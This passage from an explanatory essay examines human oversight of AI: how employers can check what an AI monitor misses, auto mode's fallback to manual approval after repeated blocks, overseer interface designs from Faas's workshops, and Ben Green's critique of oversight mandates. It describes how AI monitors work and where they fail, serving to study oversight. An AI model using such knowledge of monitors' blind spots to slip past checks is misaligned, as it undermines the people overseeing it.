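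Some errors that models share can be detected without an expert. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite statements, for example that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If two models accept both statements, they must both be wrong about one of them, and a program can count such cases without checking the arithmetic. But two models that accept the false statement and reject the true one are consistent, so this check misses them.

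To find the errors a monitor misses, an employer needs people who can judge the monitor. They could plant known errors to see how many it catches, and check a sample of what it approves. A few people could do this for a monitor that covers thousands of agents, so the employer would need far fewer experts, though they would need to be just as skilled because the errors that get past a good monitor are subtle.

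Qualified supervisors are hard to find, and their methods are immature. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

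Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and auto mode returns to manual approval after the monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks every action by hand when an agent works on the company's live infrastructure. Used this way, the monitor handles routine actions so that people have time to review the dangerous ones.

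### Better interfaces

A well-designed screen could let one overseer do the work of several by directing them to the outputs most worth checking. In the workshops on AI-graded exams, Faas and colleagues asked their 12 participants to try the overseer's job and then design such a screen on paper.

All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, so an overseer could begin with unusual answers or with students just below the pass mark. One participant wanted to start with the grades the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, because it drew them back into grading everything themselves. One of those two also separated finding errors from fixing them. These changes would save time, but without a decision on each answer, an auditor couldn't tell which answers anyone had read.

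Freedom to choose what to check also lets overseers follow their own preferences. One participant enjoyed looking for students whom the AI had marked too harshly, while another felt bad about taking points away. If everyone worked that way, marks that were too generous would mostly stand. That may be tolerable in an exam, but it would be dangerous for a radiologist to look for only one kind of error. Sorting by confidence has the same limit as escalation, since confident errors end up at the bottom of the list. An employer could reserve part of each shift for checking a random sample to cover what the sorting leaves out.

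Faas and colleagues used research into what makes work satisfying to turn the participants' ideas into twelve points for designers to consider. Participants had described feeling useless, bored and tired, and an interface that made the job more bearable might help employers keep scarce overseers. Nobody built the proposed screens or measured whether they helped people catch more errors. In the experiment described earlier, a redesigned display for software agents did not make people more accurate.

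### Not using the system

All these arrangements assume that the system will be used and that the employer must find a way to oversee it. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, rejects that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022).

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because having a human reviewer seems to answer the objections. Requiring oversight can therefore lead officials to use a system they would otherwise have rejected.

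Green proposes presuming that human oversight is ineffective "unless proven otherwise". A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

Under Green's rule, an employer without competent overseers would have no evidence to show the reviewers, so the shortage would be a reason not to deploy, whereas under the AI Act the same employer is tempted to lower its idea of "necessary competence" and carry on. Evidence for Green's rule would have to come from realistic conditions. Green has pointed out that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*),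 so a test in which rested experts take as long as they like would prove little about such a workplace.

The main objection to the rule is that doing without a system can also harm patients, and the harm can be greatest where experts are scarce. In the knee study, AI brought doctors without specialist training almost up to the specialists' unaided accuracy, while the specialists gained little. A clinic without a specialist is the least likely to be able to prove that its oversight works, yet its patients have the most to gain from the tool. If the rule kept the tool out, those patients would see a doctor with neither specialist training nor help from AI.

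Green accepts part of this, saying it is imprudent to reject algorithms entirely, but adds that declining to adopt one doesn't have to mean keeping things as they are. For instance, the clinic could send its scans to a shared centre, if the centre had the capacity. Michigan's agency could have asked claimants about a discrepancy before accusing them of fraud, which requires no algorithm or rare expertise.

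The objection is strongest for tools like the knee software, where studies have compared results with and without them. It justifies using a tool because the tool improves care, and a clinic that relies on this argument should say so instead of claiming that its doctors will catch the errors. The objection is much weaker for a system that imposes penalties, since the people wrongly accused would have been better off without the system. It is also weaker where the employer helped cause the shortage, as Michigan's agency did by laying off staff.
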